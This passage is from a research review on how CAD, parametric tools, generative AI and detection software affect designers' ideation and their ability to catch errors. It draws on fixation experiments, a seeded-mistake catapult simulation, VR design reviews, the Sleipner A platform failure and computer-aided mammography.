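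Veisz and colleagues (2012), in *Computer-aided design versus sketching*, observed a team of four mechanical engineering students through a 17-week project for an industrial sponsor. The students used CAD from the start. It generally made their early work neither faster nor better, but it clearly helped once the design had become more concrete.

The lack of early gains may mean that CAD suits detailed work better than rough concepts. But each student had less than a year of professional experience, so they may not have known when to use it. There was also only one team, so we can't tell whether students with the same brief and only pencils would have done better in the early stages. Veisz and colleagues also interviewed people in industry and found that novice and experienced users had different views of what CAD can do. This gives some support to the idea that people learn when to use a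 tool separately from how to use it.

### What practised users do differently

Software logs measure fluency more directly than surveys do. In *What Sets Proficient and Expert Users Apart?*, Deng, Chen and Olechowski (2024) gave nine proficient and ten expert CAD users 35 minutes to rebuild a part from manufacturing drawings. All of them already knew the program, which recorded their actions. The task required CAD skill but hardly any design judgment, because everyone had to produce the same part and nobody was told what it was for.

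The experts attempted an average of 80% of the part's dimensions, and the proficient users 56%. The experts got 94% of the dimensions they attempted right, and the proficient users 88%. Deng and colleagues adjusted for how much of the part each person had attempted and found that the experts cancelled about 12 operations each and used undo or redo about 4 times, compared with about 25 and 20 for the proficient users. The experts also spent about 40% less time reading the drawings. They tended to consult them quickly to check a dimension while making a feature, and to plan after finishing one. The proficient users went back to the drawings in a less organised way.

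The argument that fluency frees attention assumes, among other things, that practised users waste less effort on the tool, and these results support that assumption. They don't show what people do with the effort they save, because the task had no alternative designs to explore and no mistakes to find. The experts looked at the drawings less and copied them more accurately, but looking less might have been a disadvantage if a drawing had contained an error. Experiments with planted errors can test that.

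The participants rated their own skill. The experts had used CAD for longer, about ten years compared with seven, but the groups may also have differed in other ways. Seven of the 19 participants worked for the company that makes the program, and the lead researcher was an intern there while writing the paper. The company's involvement matters less when comparing its users with one another than it would when comparing its program with a competitor's.

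More than fifteen years after Robertson and Radcliffe's survey closed, researchers still don't agree on how to compare CAD with pen and paper. In *Investigating How Engineers Use Computer-Aided Design Versus Pen-and-Paper for Conceptual Design*, Jian, Gero and colleagues (2025) write that it "remains unclear" whether and how CAD affects creative work on early concepts. To find out, they propose having people do the same furniture-adapting task with either CAD or pen and paper. Their method combines a standard creativity test with eye-tracking and recordings of the brain's electrical activity.

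Eye-tracking could show whether designers keep returning to the same part of a design while they believe they are looking for alternatives, as it did with the chess players. To learn about fluency, Jian and colleagues would also need to compare practised CAD users with unpractised ones.

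## Laboratory comparisons of how designers explore with CAD and parametric tools

Surveys can't count the ideas that never occurred to a designer, so laboratory researchers instead show designers an example and measure how much of it reappears in their work. *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso, 2017) describes the experiments in which Jansson and Smith introduced this method in 1991. Student designers, working alone, came up with ideas for a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Some also saw a picture of an existing solution with deliberately bad features.

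*Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup* reproduces the brief, which asks for a durable cup that works with one hand and has no straw or mouthpiece. If the picture shows a mouthpiece, a student who draws one has copied something the brief forbids, and probably not because it seemed a good idea. Students who saw the pictures tended to repeat their key features, even when told not to. Leahy, Daly and colleagues report in *Design fixation from initial examples* that pointing out the flaws often didn't prevent copying either. They also consider fixation on a designer's own first ideas, which this test would miss because it counts only features of the example.

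### Counting copied features

Researchers can score copying as the fraction of an example's features that appear in a sketch, so a sketch with 5 of 14 features scores 0.36. People who have never seen the example will include some of the same features by coincidence, so fixation is the difference in scores between those who saw the example and those who didn't. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, note that Jansson and Smith's two groups produced similar numbers of designs, so counting ideas would have missed the effect.

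They also distinguish unconscious copying from consciously dismissing new ideas and from deliberately sticking to familiar ones. The rocket engineers' reluctance to rework a detailed model was at least partly conscious. The laboratory score is meant to measure unconscious copying, but a student who deliberately copies a handle because time is short gets the same score.

Purcell, Williams and colleagues (1993), in *Fixation Effects*, report that early attempts to reproduce the fixation effect largely failed. In their own experiment, designers clearly fixated when both their discipline and the picture were the same as in the original study. The original picture had no effect on designers from other disciplines, and a different picture had no effect on anyone. *Idea fixation in design* also describes fixation in mechanical engineering students but not in industrial design students.

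Purcell and colleagues suggest that an example may hold designers back when it uses principles from their own discipline. If so, knowing a subject could make people more susceptible to certain examples, whereas the strongest chess players were the least hindered by a familiar solution. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because comparing engineers with industrial designers is different from comparing experts with beginners in one discipline.

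Fixation may also depend on how the example is presented. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which it varied with an example's medium and level of detail. CAD images often contain more detail, so a fair comparison of a sketch, a photograph and a CAD image would have to show the same features in each. In *A Study on the Role of Computer-aided Design in Design Creativity* (2020), first-year students designed something in CAD after seeing either a simple or a more detailed example, and the researchers compared their designs with a control group's. Both examples led to copying, and the detailed one led to more.

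The study suggests that students may keep copied features because a CAD model, unlike a physical prototype, doesn't give immediate feedback. But all the students worked in CAD, so the experiment can't show whether they would have copied less with cardboard or a pencil.

### Recording designers as they work

Copied features are evidence of a designer's result but not of the process behind it, which researchers study with protocol analysis. Designers say what they are thinking while they work, or comment on a recording afterwards. Researchers divide the transcript into short segments and label each by what the designer was doing, such as setting a goal or examining the shape on the screen. A single session can produce more than 200 segments, which helps explain why these studies have so few participants.

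Several laboratory studies compare parametric modelling with ordinary geometric modelling, in which the designer draws and alters the shape directly. In *Comparing Designers’ Problem-Solving Behavior*, Yu, Gu and Ostwald (2013) recorded seven designers working in both environments. The designers developed early concepts for buildings of about 6,000 square metres, without detailed layouts. Sessions averaged 43 minutes with the geometric tool and 47 with the parametric one.

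The researchers compared twelve categories of thought and activity and found no statistically significant difference between the tools in any of them. The category closest to checking is evaluation, in which designers compare how the design behaves with how they want it to behave. It made up 17% of design steps with the geometric tool and 18% with the parametric one. Designers reconsidered what they wanted from the building in light of its form in 9% of steps with the geometric tool and 13% with the parametric one, which was the strongest hint of a difference. With only seven people, the study could have missed quite large effects in either direction.

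The same researchers later assessed the quality of the designs. In *Evaluating creativity in parametric design environments and geometric modelling environments* (Yu, Gu and Ostwald, 2018), eight professional architects completed two tasks of similar complexity, one in each environment. Nineteen experts then judged the designs for innovation, usefulness and unexpectedness. The results favoured the parametric tool, though the researchers say only that it "potentially enhances" creativity. Because each architect used both tools, the result can't come from having more talented people in one group. The large panel makes the ratings more reliable, but it doesn't make up for having only eight architects.

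Tünger and Pektaş (2020), in *A comparison of the cognitive actions of designers*, found disadvantages to parametric modelling. Their participants used Rhinoceros for geometric modelling and Grasshopper for parametric modelling, then talked through their work. In Grasshopper, designers build a diagram of rules that generates the shape, so they have to pay attention to both. Participants performed more mental actions per minute in Grasshopper, which Tünger and Pektaş attribute to the added diagram. In Rhinoceros, they looked at their designs more, thought more about how people would use the product, set more goals and produced more alternatives.

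These findings fit the worry that a tool can distract from the work. But only six design students took part, according to Tünger's thesis, *Comparing designers' cognitive behaviors in geometry-based and parametric 3D modeling environments*. Students who are still learning to build the rules may look at their designs less for that reason alone, and the difference might shrink with practice.

### A thousand roofs and four roofs

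Tünger and Pektaş also found that the students produced fewer "topologically different" alternatives with the parametric tool. Two designs are topologically different if their parts connect differently, which roughly means that one is a new scheme rather than an adjustment of the other. For example, replacing a table's four legs with a wall bracket makes it topologically different, but stretching it does not.

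Suppose a designer models a pavilion roof that rests on columns, with ten possible values each for its height, its curvature and the spacing of the columns. The model contains 1,000 variants of one scheme. A second designer sketches four schemes, one on columns, one hung from the neighbouring buildings, one inflated and one dug into a slope. If the client then rules out columns, the first designer can't use any of the 1,000 variants, while the second still has three pavilions to choose from.

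If columns are the right choice, the first designer can quickly find the height and spacing that let in the most light, while the second may be stuck with a mediocre sketch. Parametric tools may therefore lead designers to explore more variations of one scheme but fewer different schemes. Davis's point that some changes require rebuilding the model would explain this, because a new scheme usually needs new rules.

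This may also explain how both studies could be right. The experts in the 2018 study judged finished designs, whereas Tünger and Pektaş counted the different schemes. An architect who considers only one scheme but refines it well can produce an excellent building. The participants also differed, since professionals probably know more than students about both architecture and their software, and neither study can separate the two.

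The thesis *Cognitive comparison of using hand sketching and parametric tools* included three inexperienced and three experienced graduate architecture students, who worked both by hand and in Grasshopper. Their thinking differed significantly between the two, and all six considered Grasshopper useful for early concepts. With only three students in each group, one unusual student could easily create or hide a difference between experienced and inexperienced users.

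Tufail, Park and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical study of cognitive load and constraint-driven innovation*, compared digital and traditional tools among 16 master's students in product design, who worked on a flower lamp and a gift box with a mechanism. The researchers judged 63% of the traditional group's concepts to be novel, against 25% of the digital group's. The digital group also had to put more mental effort into managing the interface and switching attention. Digital tools made the gift box task easier, but not the lamp task.

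In groups of eight, 63% and 25% would be five students and two. If the percentages represent those counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. The researchers also didn't assign tools at random. The traditional group specialised in hand drawing and physical prototypes, and the digital group in CAD and interface software, so nobody had to struggle with an unfamiliar tool. But people who choose to specialise in drawing may have different ideas from people who choose CAD. The digital tools also included web browsers and AI platforms, so even a reliable difference wouldn't isolate the effect of CAD.

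### When the examples come from an image generator

Generative AI can supply designers with new examples throughout a task, and researchers have tested its use with the method Jansson and Smith introduced. In 2023, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues gave 60 participants, mostly students and all with some visual design experience, 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind and intelligent chatbot. Everyone first saw an example avatar with 14 distinctive features. Twenty people then worked without help, twenty could use Google's image search, and twenty could use Midjourney V4, which generates pictures from written prompts.

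The statistical model's estimates imply that a typical sketch contained 24% of the example's features when people worked without help, 33% with image search and 35% with Midjourney. Most of the increase seen with Midjourney therefore also occurred with ordinary pictures from the web. The difference between Midjourney and image search is smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate.

Later papers can make the result sound more specific to AI than it was. *FocusGen* (2026), which presents a design tool with a simulated focus group, cites the experiment as evidence that AI image generators increase fixation "compared to traditional inspiration sources", with fewer and less varied ideas. But compared with no help, image search reduced the number of ideas by about 39% and Midjourney by about 19%, and image search also reduced variety more. The estimate for Midjourney is so uncertain that the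 tool may not have reduced the number of ideas.

Midjourney users also spent part of their 20 minutes writing prompts and looking at pictures. After accounting for the time each person spent sketching, the researchers found no sign that Midjourney reduced the number of sketches. Fluency could plausibly remove this loss of sketching time, since a practised user would need less time to get a useful picture, but the copying might remain.

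Two of the other measures are more relevant to groups, and one of them is originality. The researchers sorted all 277 sketches into 83 types and scored each sketch by the share of other participants who had not drawn the same type. The estimated average was 0.86 without help and 0.83 with Midjourney, which means that about 8 of the 59 other participants had the same type of idea as an unaided participant, and about 10 had the same type as a Midjourney user. The researchers were fairly confident that this small increase in overlap was real.

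The fixation score may underestimate the problem. Some participants stopped following the example and began following Midjourney's pictures, which the researchers call "fixation displacement". Someone who copies an AI-generated robot in every detail will get a low score if the robot doesn't resemble the original avatar. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026), a study of people designing health interfaces with generative AI, raises a related difficulty. When the AI turns a person's idea into a working prototype, it's hard to tell which features the person wanted and which the system added. A researcher could then mistake the system's tendencies for the person's fixation.

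Seeing good examples can still be worthwhile. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, point to design contests, where letting entrants see the leading submissions produces better designs on average but much less original ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether the organiser needs one strong design or a wide range.

More recent experiments suggest that the effect depends on how and when people see the AI's ideas. *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2025. In one, by Qin and colleagues, writers converged on a language model's suggestions if they consulted it before thinking of their own ideas, but not if they consulted it afterwards. In the other, by Ashkinaze and colleagues, merely seeing AI examples could make a group's ideas more diverse. One experiment with Midjourney V4 is therefore not enough to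 conclude that generative AI always narrows design.

### Five times as many ideas

Huang and colleagues' own study, published in October 2026, had far more participants than the parametric experiments. The researchers assigned 148 teams of three students to different schedules of access to the language model DeepSeek V3.2. Each team had to combine two everyday objects, such as a backpack and a pet accessory, into one or more products. The teams had 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to select and develop the best, and 10 for a final review.

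Teams that could use the model during the search wrote down 19.8 distinct ideas, compared with 3.9 for teams without AI. Only 1.3 of the 19.8 were the teams' own and the rest came from the model, though teams may have discussed other ideas that they didn't write down. Four experts rated the final proposals at 4.88 on average for teams that could use the model during the search, 4.52 for teams that could use it only while selecting, and 4.39 for teams without AI.

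Huang and colleagues attribute the benefit of early access to having more ideas to choose from. Even if the AI's ideas are no better on average than the team's own, the best two of 20 will usually be better than the best two of 4. If teams always recognised their best ideas, this would raise the average rating by 0.46 points, close to the observed 0.49. Real teams presumably choose less well, so the agreement is only a rough check.

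This is good evidence that an assistant can widen what a team considers while reducing what its members contribute. It doesn't show whether different teams considered different things. Ten unaided teams working on the same task would have 39 ideas between them if no two teams shared an idea. Ten teams with early access would have about 198 if all their ideas were different, but only about 32 if the model gave every team the same ones and only the members' own ideas differed. The true number is presumably in between. The researchers used a setting that makes the model's answers less varied, which would increase the overlap, but each team's chat also influenced what the model suggested.

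Teams with late access began selecting with 3.8 ideas, about the same as teams without AI, but only 11% of those ideas reappeared in their submissions, compared with 32% for unaided teams. They submitted 73% more proposals than unaided teams, but the experts' average rating was not detectably higher. When ten language models scored the same proposals, their scores reflected the benefit of having AI but showed no difference between early and late access. Anyone relying on these scores would have missed a difference that human experts noticed, though the experts agreed with one another only modestly.

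Huang and colleagues recruited students who already used generative AI frequently, so their results are less likely to reflect trouble with the tool than results from people's first day with it. They didn't set out to vary fluency, but one of their comparisons comes close to doing so. Teams with access throughout the session had already used the model for 15 minutes when they started selecting, while teams with late access had not yet used it in the task. During selection, the teams with earlier access devoted 11% of their requests to new ideas, compared with 29% for teams with late access, and were about half as likely to copy the model's output nearly word for word into their submission.

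The researchers assigned access at random, so the earlier access must have caused the difference. The teams that had it were more used to the assistant, which might have made them more selective. But they also had about three times as many ideas, and Huang and colleagues think this made new suggestions less valuable. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because no team got the extra practice without the chance to collect more ideas.

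## Experiments on whether engineers notice mistakes in models and drawings

Thinking of designs and finding faults in them are different tasks, so a designer who considers only one scheme may check it more thoroughly than a designer who considers ten. One of the most informative experiments on checking varied the procedure engineers followed, not their software.

### A catapult with the wrong arms

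Savoie and Frey (2012), in *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models*, asked 54 engineers to improve a design using a simulation that contained a mistake, without telling them about it. Such mistakes are common. Savoie and Frey cite an estimate that commercial simulation software has eight to twelve serious faults per thousand lines of code.

The participants worked at Draper Laboratory, a non-profit engineering company with many space and defence projects. They had a median of 12 years' work experience, and most had graduate degrees. The simulation represented a small catapult, and the goal was to land a ball as close as possible to a target 2.44 metres away. Engineers could change seven factors, each with two settings: humidity, temperature, launch angle, type of ball, number of rubber bands, and the arm's material and initial pullback.

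The researchers had swapped the masses of the two arms. Aluminium is heavier than magnesium, so an aluminium arm should throw the ball less far, but in the simulation it threw it farther. The arm's material had the third-largest effect on distance of the seven factors, so the mistake wasn't subtle. The experimenter told everyone to treat the simulation as if a colleague had given it to them and they were running it for the first time.

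Savoie and Frey randomly assigned half the engineers to change one factor at a time, starting with every factor at its standard setting. If a change improved the result, they kept it. Otherwise, they reversed it before moving on to the next factor. The other half followed a fractional factorial plan, a fixed list of eight trials from which an engineer can estimate the average effects of all seven factors.

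The table shows which factors, lettered A to G, are at their alternative setting in each trial. The one-factor trials depend on the results, and in this example only changes to A and D improved the design.

| Trial | One factor at a time | Best earlier trial | Fractional factorial plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | – | none |
| 2 | A | 1 | D, E, F, G |
| 3 | A, B | 2 | B, C, F, G |
| 4 | A, C | 2 | B, C, D, E |
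| 5 | A, D | 2 | A, C, E, G |
| 6 | A, D, E | 5 | A, C, D, F |
| 7 | A, D, F | 5 | A, B, E, F |
| 8 | A, D, G | 5 | A, B, D, G |

In the one-factor procedure, each trial differs from the best earlier one in a single factor, whereas any two trials in the factorial plan differ in four. The factorial plan is efficient because each factor has its alternative setting in half of the trials, and the other factors balance out between the two halves. The engineer estimates a factor's effect by subtracting the average result of one half from that of the other. No other plan with eight trials estimates seven effects more precisely.

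But the plan also makes the individual results hard to check. An engineer who changes only the arm from magnesium to aluminium just has to know that a heavier arm throws less far. Between the first two trials of the factorial plan, the arm, launch angle, rubber bands and temperature all change. Savoie and Frey list the average effect of each factor. If we add these up and ignore the smaller effects of particular combinations, the change in distance should be proportional to

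−0.25 (arm) + 0.17 (angle) − 0.39 (bands) − 0.03 (temperature) = −0.50

Swapping the arms reverses the sign of the first term:

+0.25 + 0.17 − 0.39 − 0.03 = 0

The ball should fall well short of where it landed in the first trial, but in the simulation it lands in about the same place. To find this suspicious, an engineer has to judge the direction and rough size of all four effects. Someone who greatly overestimates the effect of the launch angle would expect the changes to cancel out, so they would see nothing wrong.

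### Who noticed, and who looked surprised

After the task, the experimenter asked the engineers whether the results had seemed reasonable and, if not, which factor was the problem. Of the 27 who had changed one factor at a time, 14 identified the arm's material, compared with only one of the 27 who had followed the factorial plan. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 8,000 such experiments.

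From the second trial on, the engineers also had to predict each result before they saw it. Savoie and Frey added this step to keep them from following the procedure mechanically, a risk they connect with automation bias. The gap appeared even with this step. Predicting may still have helped, since every group did it and there was no comparison group, but it clearly wasn't enough for the engineers who used the factorial plan. Writing down a judgment in advance helps people catch a mistake only if they trust that judgment enough to question a result that contradicts it, and a guess about the sum of four effects may be too uncertain to earn that trust.

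The engineers usually based a prediction on an earlier result and adjusted it, as people do in anchoring. The mistake could therefore become apparent when the new trial used a different arm from the earlier one. Two analysts rated whether the engineers looked surprised in videos of their reactions. The results below are for the cases where the analysts agreed.

| Procedure | Looked surprised when the mistake affected the comparison | Looked surprised otherwise |
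|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 22 of 26 (85%) | 52 of 131 (40%) |
| Fractional factorial plan | 22 of 46 (48%) | 43 of 102 (42%) |

Engineers who used the factorial plan encountered the mistake more often, but it surprised them barely more than correct results did. This suggests that most of them had no clear expectation of what the results should be. The surprise ratings are a rough measure, though, because some engineers looked surprised when their own predictions turned out to be right.

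The engineers in this group had another chance to notice the mistake after the eight trials, when they saw the estimated effect of each factor. The effect of the arm's material had the wrong sign. Savoie and Frey offer three possible reasons why so few objected. The engineers may have been reluctant to challenge a result from a respected statistical method. They may have forgotten what they had expected by the time they saw the estimates. Or the plan may have taken so much effort that they had little left for checking, in which case the gap might shrink in real projects that last for weeks.

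Domain expertise helped engineers identify the mistake, but less than changing one factor at a time did. Before using the simulation, the engineers predicted whether each factor would increase or decrease the distance, and the researchers used the number of correct predictions to measure their knowledge. According to the researchers' statistical model, an engineer with average knowledge had a 47% chance of identifying the mistake when changing one factor at a time and a 3% chance with the factorial plan. For an engineer one standard deviation above average, the chances were 73% and 7%.

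More knowledgeable engineers were better at finding the mistake, but the experiment doesn't show whether their knowledge protected them from the effect of the procedure. The figures above seem to show that knowledge was of little use to people who followed the factorial plan, but they depend on the model's assumption that knowledge multiplies the odds of success by the same amount under both procedures. The second group had only one success, which is too few to check that assumption.

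The experiment didn't test fluency either. Everyone received instructions for their procedure on the day, and the experimenter made sure they followed it. A dozen engineers described their knowledge of experimental design as intermediate and several more as expert, but that doesn't show they had practised this plan. Someone who has used factorial plans for years might routinely check every estimated effect against basic physics, or might have stopped questioning the estimates.

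The result may not apply elsewhere for other reasons too. Savoie and Frey used one simulation, one mistake and one company, and only about 7% of the engineers they invited took part. The mistake also depended on a single factor, which suits the procedure of changing one factor at a time. Engineers using that procedure might never come across a mistake that appeared only when two particular settings occurred together. The engineers also worked alone and saw only the distance of each throw. A colleague or an animation of the throw might have revealed the problem.

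Still, the finding matters for parametric models, which make it easy to change many values at once. Savoie and Frey recommend spot checks, where an engineer starts with a well-understood case, changes one thing and checks whether the output moves in the expected direction. Reviewers of AI-written code may face a similar difficulty when one revision changes four parts of a calculation and the tests show only the final number.

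### Faults that building a model reveals

*Learning from Errors in Design* (2025) describes a more ordinary checking task. Researchers added errors to a two-dimensional drawing and asked 38 students in a CAD course to find them, first by looking at the drawing and then while building a three-dimensional model from it. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 90%, depending on the type of error. From the drawing alone, students most often found wrong dimensions and breaches of basic drawing standards. They were worst at finding errors in annotations, the sheet format and title block, and the use of more advanced standards.

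With a range that wide, an overall detection rate is a poor measure of how carefully someone checks. The researchers could have raised or lowered it by adding more wrong dimensions or more faulty title blocks. The same problem affects any comparison of tools that combines different types of seeded faults into one score.

Students found a further 5% of the errors while building the model, mainly in dimensions. This makes sense, because a student can't model a part without using its dimensions but can finish it without reading the title block. The extra detections may also have come from spending more time with the drawing, since everyone built the model after checking the drawing. To separate the two explanations, half of the students would have to check the drawing again instead of building the model.

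The researchers didn't group the students by how much they had practised CAD, so we can't tell from the results whether fluent modellers, who may spend less time reading the drawings, notice more or fewer of the errors that modelling can reveal.

### The same model on a screen and in a headset

Many experiments on design review compare viewing a three-dimensional model on an ordinary screen with viewing it in a virtual reality headset. The headset gives people a stronger sense of the model's size and of where they are standing.

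Results conflict on whether reviewers find more problems in virtual reality. Horvat, Škec and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Virtual Reality and Desktop Interface for Reviewing 3D CAD Models*, describe earlier studies in which they found more, and others in which they found the same number or fewer. *Analyzing the potential of Virtual Reality for engineering design review* (2019) reports that people in a real industrial design review saw slightly more faults in virtual reality than with CAD on a screen. The researchers had developed the virtual reality tool themselves, so they had a stake in the result.

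*Comparing design review outcomes in immersive and non-immersive collaborative virtual environments* (Horvat, Martinec and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite. Ten teams of three identified fewer problems when using headsets than when using a shared CAD program on ordinary computers, and the types of problem differed slightly. The researchers suggest that each technology may suit different designs, but ten teams are too few to show which.

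The result also depends on what the headset is compared with. *A systematic review and analysis of the viability of virtual reality (VR)* (2024) cites an experiment in which students found notably more errors in a virtual reality game than in two-dimensional drawings. But earlier work cited in the 2019 study of CAD models found that people also notice more problems in a three-dimensional model on a screen than in flat drawings. Some of the game's advantage may therefore come from the third dimension, which doesn't require a headset.

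Horvat, Škec and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps explain why results vary. They showed 15 engineering students models ranging from a single component to a hydraulic press and asked whether they could tell how large each one was. On the screen, all the students could judge the size of the press, but none could judge the size of the component. In the headset, they could all judge the size of every model, often by comparing it with their own bodies or the controllers in their hands.

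A reviewer wearing a headset may therefore be more likely to notice that a handle is too small for a hand. We have no reason to expect the same advantage for a wrong tolerance or a missing note. The experiment measured students' sense of size, not how many faults they found. Everyone also used the screen first, so some of the improvement with the headset may have come from practice with the questions.

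*Measuring the Impact of Immersive Virtual Reality on Construction Design Review Applications* (2021) reports a larger test with 24 novices in construction engineering and 24 industry experts. The researchers randomly assigned them to a headset or a desktop monitor. The headset significantly improved their detection of design errors and planning of the construction sequence, but it didn't help significantly in every task. The improvements ranged from 18% to 59%.

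ENR's news article *CII Study Finds Virtual Reality Helps Reduce Design Errors*, which appears to cover the same project, reports results by experience. With virtual reality, people with less than three years in the industry doubled their ability to spot design errors, while more experienced workers improved less. The experienced workers improved the most at spotting mistakes in the construction sequence, more than doubling their ability. These gains exceed the largest one in the paper, so they presumably come from smaller groups or a different measure. If they are correct, whether experienced people benefit more from a new tool depends on the type of mistake.

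People in these experiments are often much more familiar with the screen than with the headset. In the experiment on judging size, all the students had passed a CAD course, but eight had never used virtual reality and six had used it for ten minutes at most. People may do worse in a headset because they haven't yet learned to use it, or better because it is new to them. In another experiment, Fiorentino, Klose and Alemanno (2020) planted 13 errors in models of a two-storey house and recruited ten students who already knew the desktop version of the CAD program. The students clearly preferred virtual reality, but the mental effort required by the two versions did not differ significantly.

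### Fewer errors in CAD drawings

CAD can also prevent errors, leaving reviewers fewer to find. In *Impacts of CAD on design realization*, De Lapp, Ford and colleagues (2004) compared handmade and CAD versions of shop drawings, the detailed drawings in which contractors show how they will carry out an architect's or engineer's design. They counted notes, corrections and mistakes in transferring information. The CAD drawings did better, and the researchers conclude that CAD can improve accuracy and lower the cost of a project.

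A drafter who copies a dimension by hand can misread it, whereas a CAD program can copy it exactly. This benefit could easily outweigh a small loss of attention during review. If CAD halved the errors in a set of drawings from 20 to 10, and reviewers' detection rate fell from 60% to 50%, they would find 5 errors instead of 12, but only 5 would remain instead of 8.

But a case study can't rule out other differences between the projects or the people who made the drawings. The number of corrections is also an ambiguous measure, because a drawing can have few corrections if it has few errors or if the reviewer missed some. Reviewers might check a neat CAD drawing less closely because it looks finished, as happened with the rocket engineers' detailed models.

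Anadol and Akin (1993) compared the number of change orders, which are formal changes to the agreed work, in building projects with conventional and computer-made drawings. They found support for the idea that computers make drawings more accurate. Change orders are useful evidence because construction can expose errors that every reviewer missed. However, they can also occur when the drawings are perfect, because clients change their minds.

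Preventing copying errors doesn't help an engineer recognise that a calculated result is wrong. In Hanson's *Blinded by the Byte*, an engineering professor recounts a common complaint from teachers that students are very good at modelling but can't tell whether their results are reasonable. In this report's terms, such students have tool fluency without enough domain expertise.

Hanson interviewed 35 structural engineers about 71 discovered errors. Almost a fifth were found only in the field, where errors are most expensive to fix. Engineers had found two-fifths using skills they had been taught. In a multiple-choice test, practising engineers picked the most reasonable result almost twice as often as students with a traditional education. Students whom Hanson had taught to evaluate results came much closer to the practising engineers, and those in an advanced course were better at justifying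 their answers.

This is encouraging evidence that people can learn to check a computer's results without years on the job. But the students were told that some answers were less reasonable than others, while the engineers with the faulty catapult had no such hint. Hanson also doesn't report whether the best modellers were worse at checking, so the complaint about fluent students remains an impression.

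### Sleipner A and the limits of hindsight

On 23 August 1991, the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord. Norwegian Contractors had built it for the state oil company, Statoil. The base had 24 large hollow cells, with small triangular spaces called tricells between them. A tricell wall broke while the builders were lowering the base into deep water to attach the deck, and water rushed in. Everyone on board escaped, but the structure imploded on its way down. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

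The designers had used finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces in each. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), the calculated shear forces in the area that failed were 53% of the correct values. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation that advised the investigators, blamed the loss on a combination of this error and poorly anchored reinforcement.

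Collins and colleagues describe a second problem with the calculations. The software checked several thousand places in the structure under several hundred loads, then identified critical places that engineers could check by hand. It underestimated the forces at the ends of the tricell walls and overestimated their strength, so it didn't identify the places that were about to fail as critical.

This resembles an AI assistant leaving the most serious fault off its list. Engineers who carefully checked every place on the list by hand would still have missed the weak walls. Formal quality assurance also failed to catch them, and Statoil found that the designers had rarely evaluated the computer's results independently. Collins and colleagues argue that engineers should always do simple hand calculations as well. For the replacement, engineers returned to slide-rule-era methods and finished designing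 the whole structure before the new computer results were available.

The designers may not have simply trusted their software and stopped looking. Wackers (2004) read internal reports and interviewed engineers who had worked on the design. *Resonating Cultures*, the resulting study, quotes and disputes a marine engineering professor's remark that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the results couldn't be right.

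One disputed choice was the shape of the small pieces into which the analysis divided the structure. Some were skewed, which can make the results less accurate. An engineering firm on the project raised the issue in October 1988, and a company responsible for outside checks was also concerned. Two consultants then reviewed every skewed piece and proposed changes to some. The team kept the ones in the tricells, whose angles were off by 13 and 26 degrees, because according to their handbook, results were generally good up to 45 degrees. Similar pieces had appeared in the analysis of an earlier platform.

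The designers had therefore looked at this part of the analysis, discussed it and misjudged it. A tool that flagged the skewed pieces would have added nothing to what they already knew. Trust in the software did affect another decision. Someone proposed putting a minimum amount of reinforcement at every level of the structure, whatever the calculations showed. The team rejected this partly to save weight and money, and partly because they were confident the analysis was accurate.

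A calculation that misses nearly half of the force on a wall is wrong, whether or not anyone could reasonably have noticed. Wackers therefore goes too far in concluding that there was "no error" during the design work because the team broke no clear rule and made choices that seemed sensible at the time. Some of the evidence, including a 1995 report in which the design team answered accusations against it, also comes from people with reason to defend themselves. But Wackers is right that we can't tell how visible an error was before the wall broke just from knowing that it existed.

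Investigators knew that the structure had sunk and soon knew roughly where to look. A senior engineer from Norwegian Contractors recalled that he recognised the danger when the investigating committee showed him the geometry of the tricell corners. The designers had to consider those corners along with thousands of other places, before any of them had failed.

We can't isolate the effect of tool fluency from this accident either. The company's engineers had used the analysis program in ten large studies, but the company had never before taken charge of the main analysis for a platform of this kind. The engineers could have been too comfortable with the program, too inexperienced with the job, or neither. Engineers had also used sophisticated software to design earlier platforms that survived. Investigators seldom examine successful structures this closely, so we don't know how many weak places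 in those platforms the software missed, or how many of those engineers found by hand.

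## Medical readers who work with detection software

Breast screening programmes know much more about their misses than the builders of offshore platforms do, because a woman whose cancer the readers overlooked often returns with symptoms. Researchers can then check whether the detection software had marked the cancer on her old mammogram. This lets them count flagged and unflagged missed cancers separately, without planting artificial ones in the images.

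The record also goes back to 1998, when US regulators approved the R2 ImageChecker, an early program for mammograms. A human reader sees the program's marks and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. A reader's sensitivity is the share of cancers they recall, and their specificity is the share of healthy women they don't recall.

A missed cancer isn't always a mistake, though. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the images of 46 cancers found between screenings and classed 41% of the images as true negatives, meaning that the screening result had been right. Researchers therefore need to compare how people read the same images with and without the software.

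### Cancers the software left unmarked

In a British trial of the ImageChecker, 50 readers examined 180 cases with and without its marks, and on average the marks made no significant difference. The trial included few cancers that the software had missed. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) focuses on such cancers, using a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. Twenty readers from the trial examined the set with the software's marks. They chose to recall so few of the patients with cancer that the researchers asked 19 other readers to examine the same cases without the software.

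| Cancers | Recalled with the software | Recalled without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong places (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. Among the rest, readers still recalled fewer of the unmarked cancers with the software (33%) than without it (54%).

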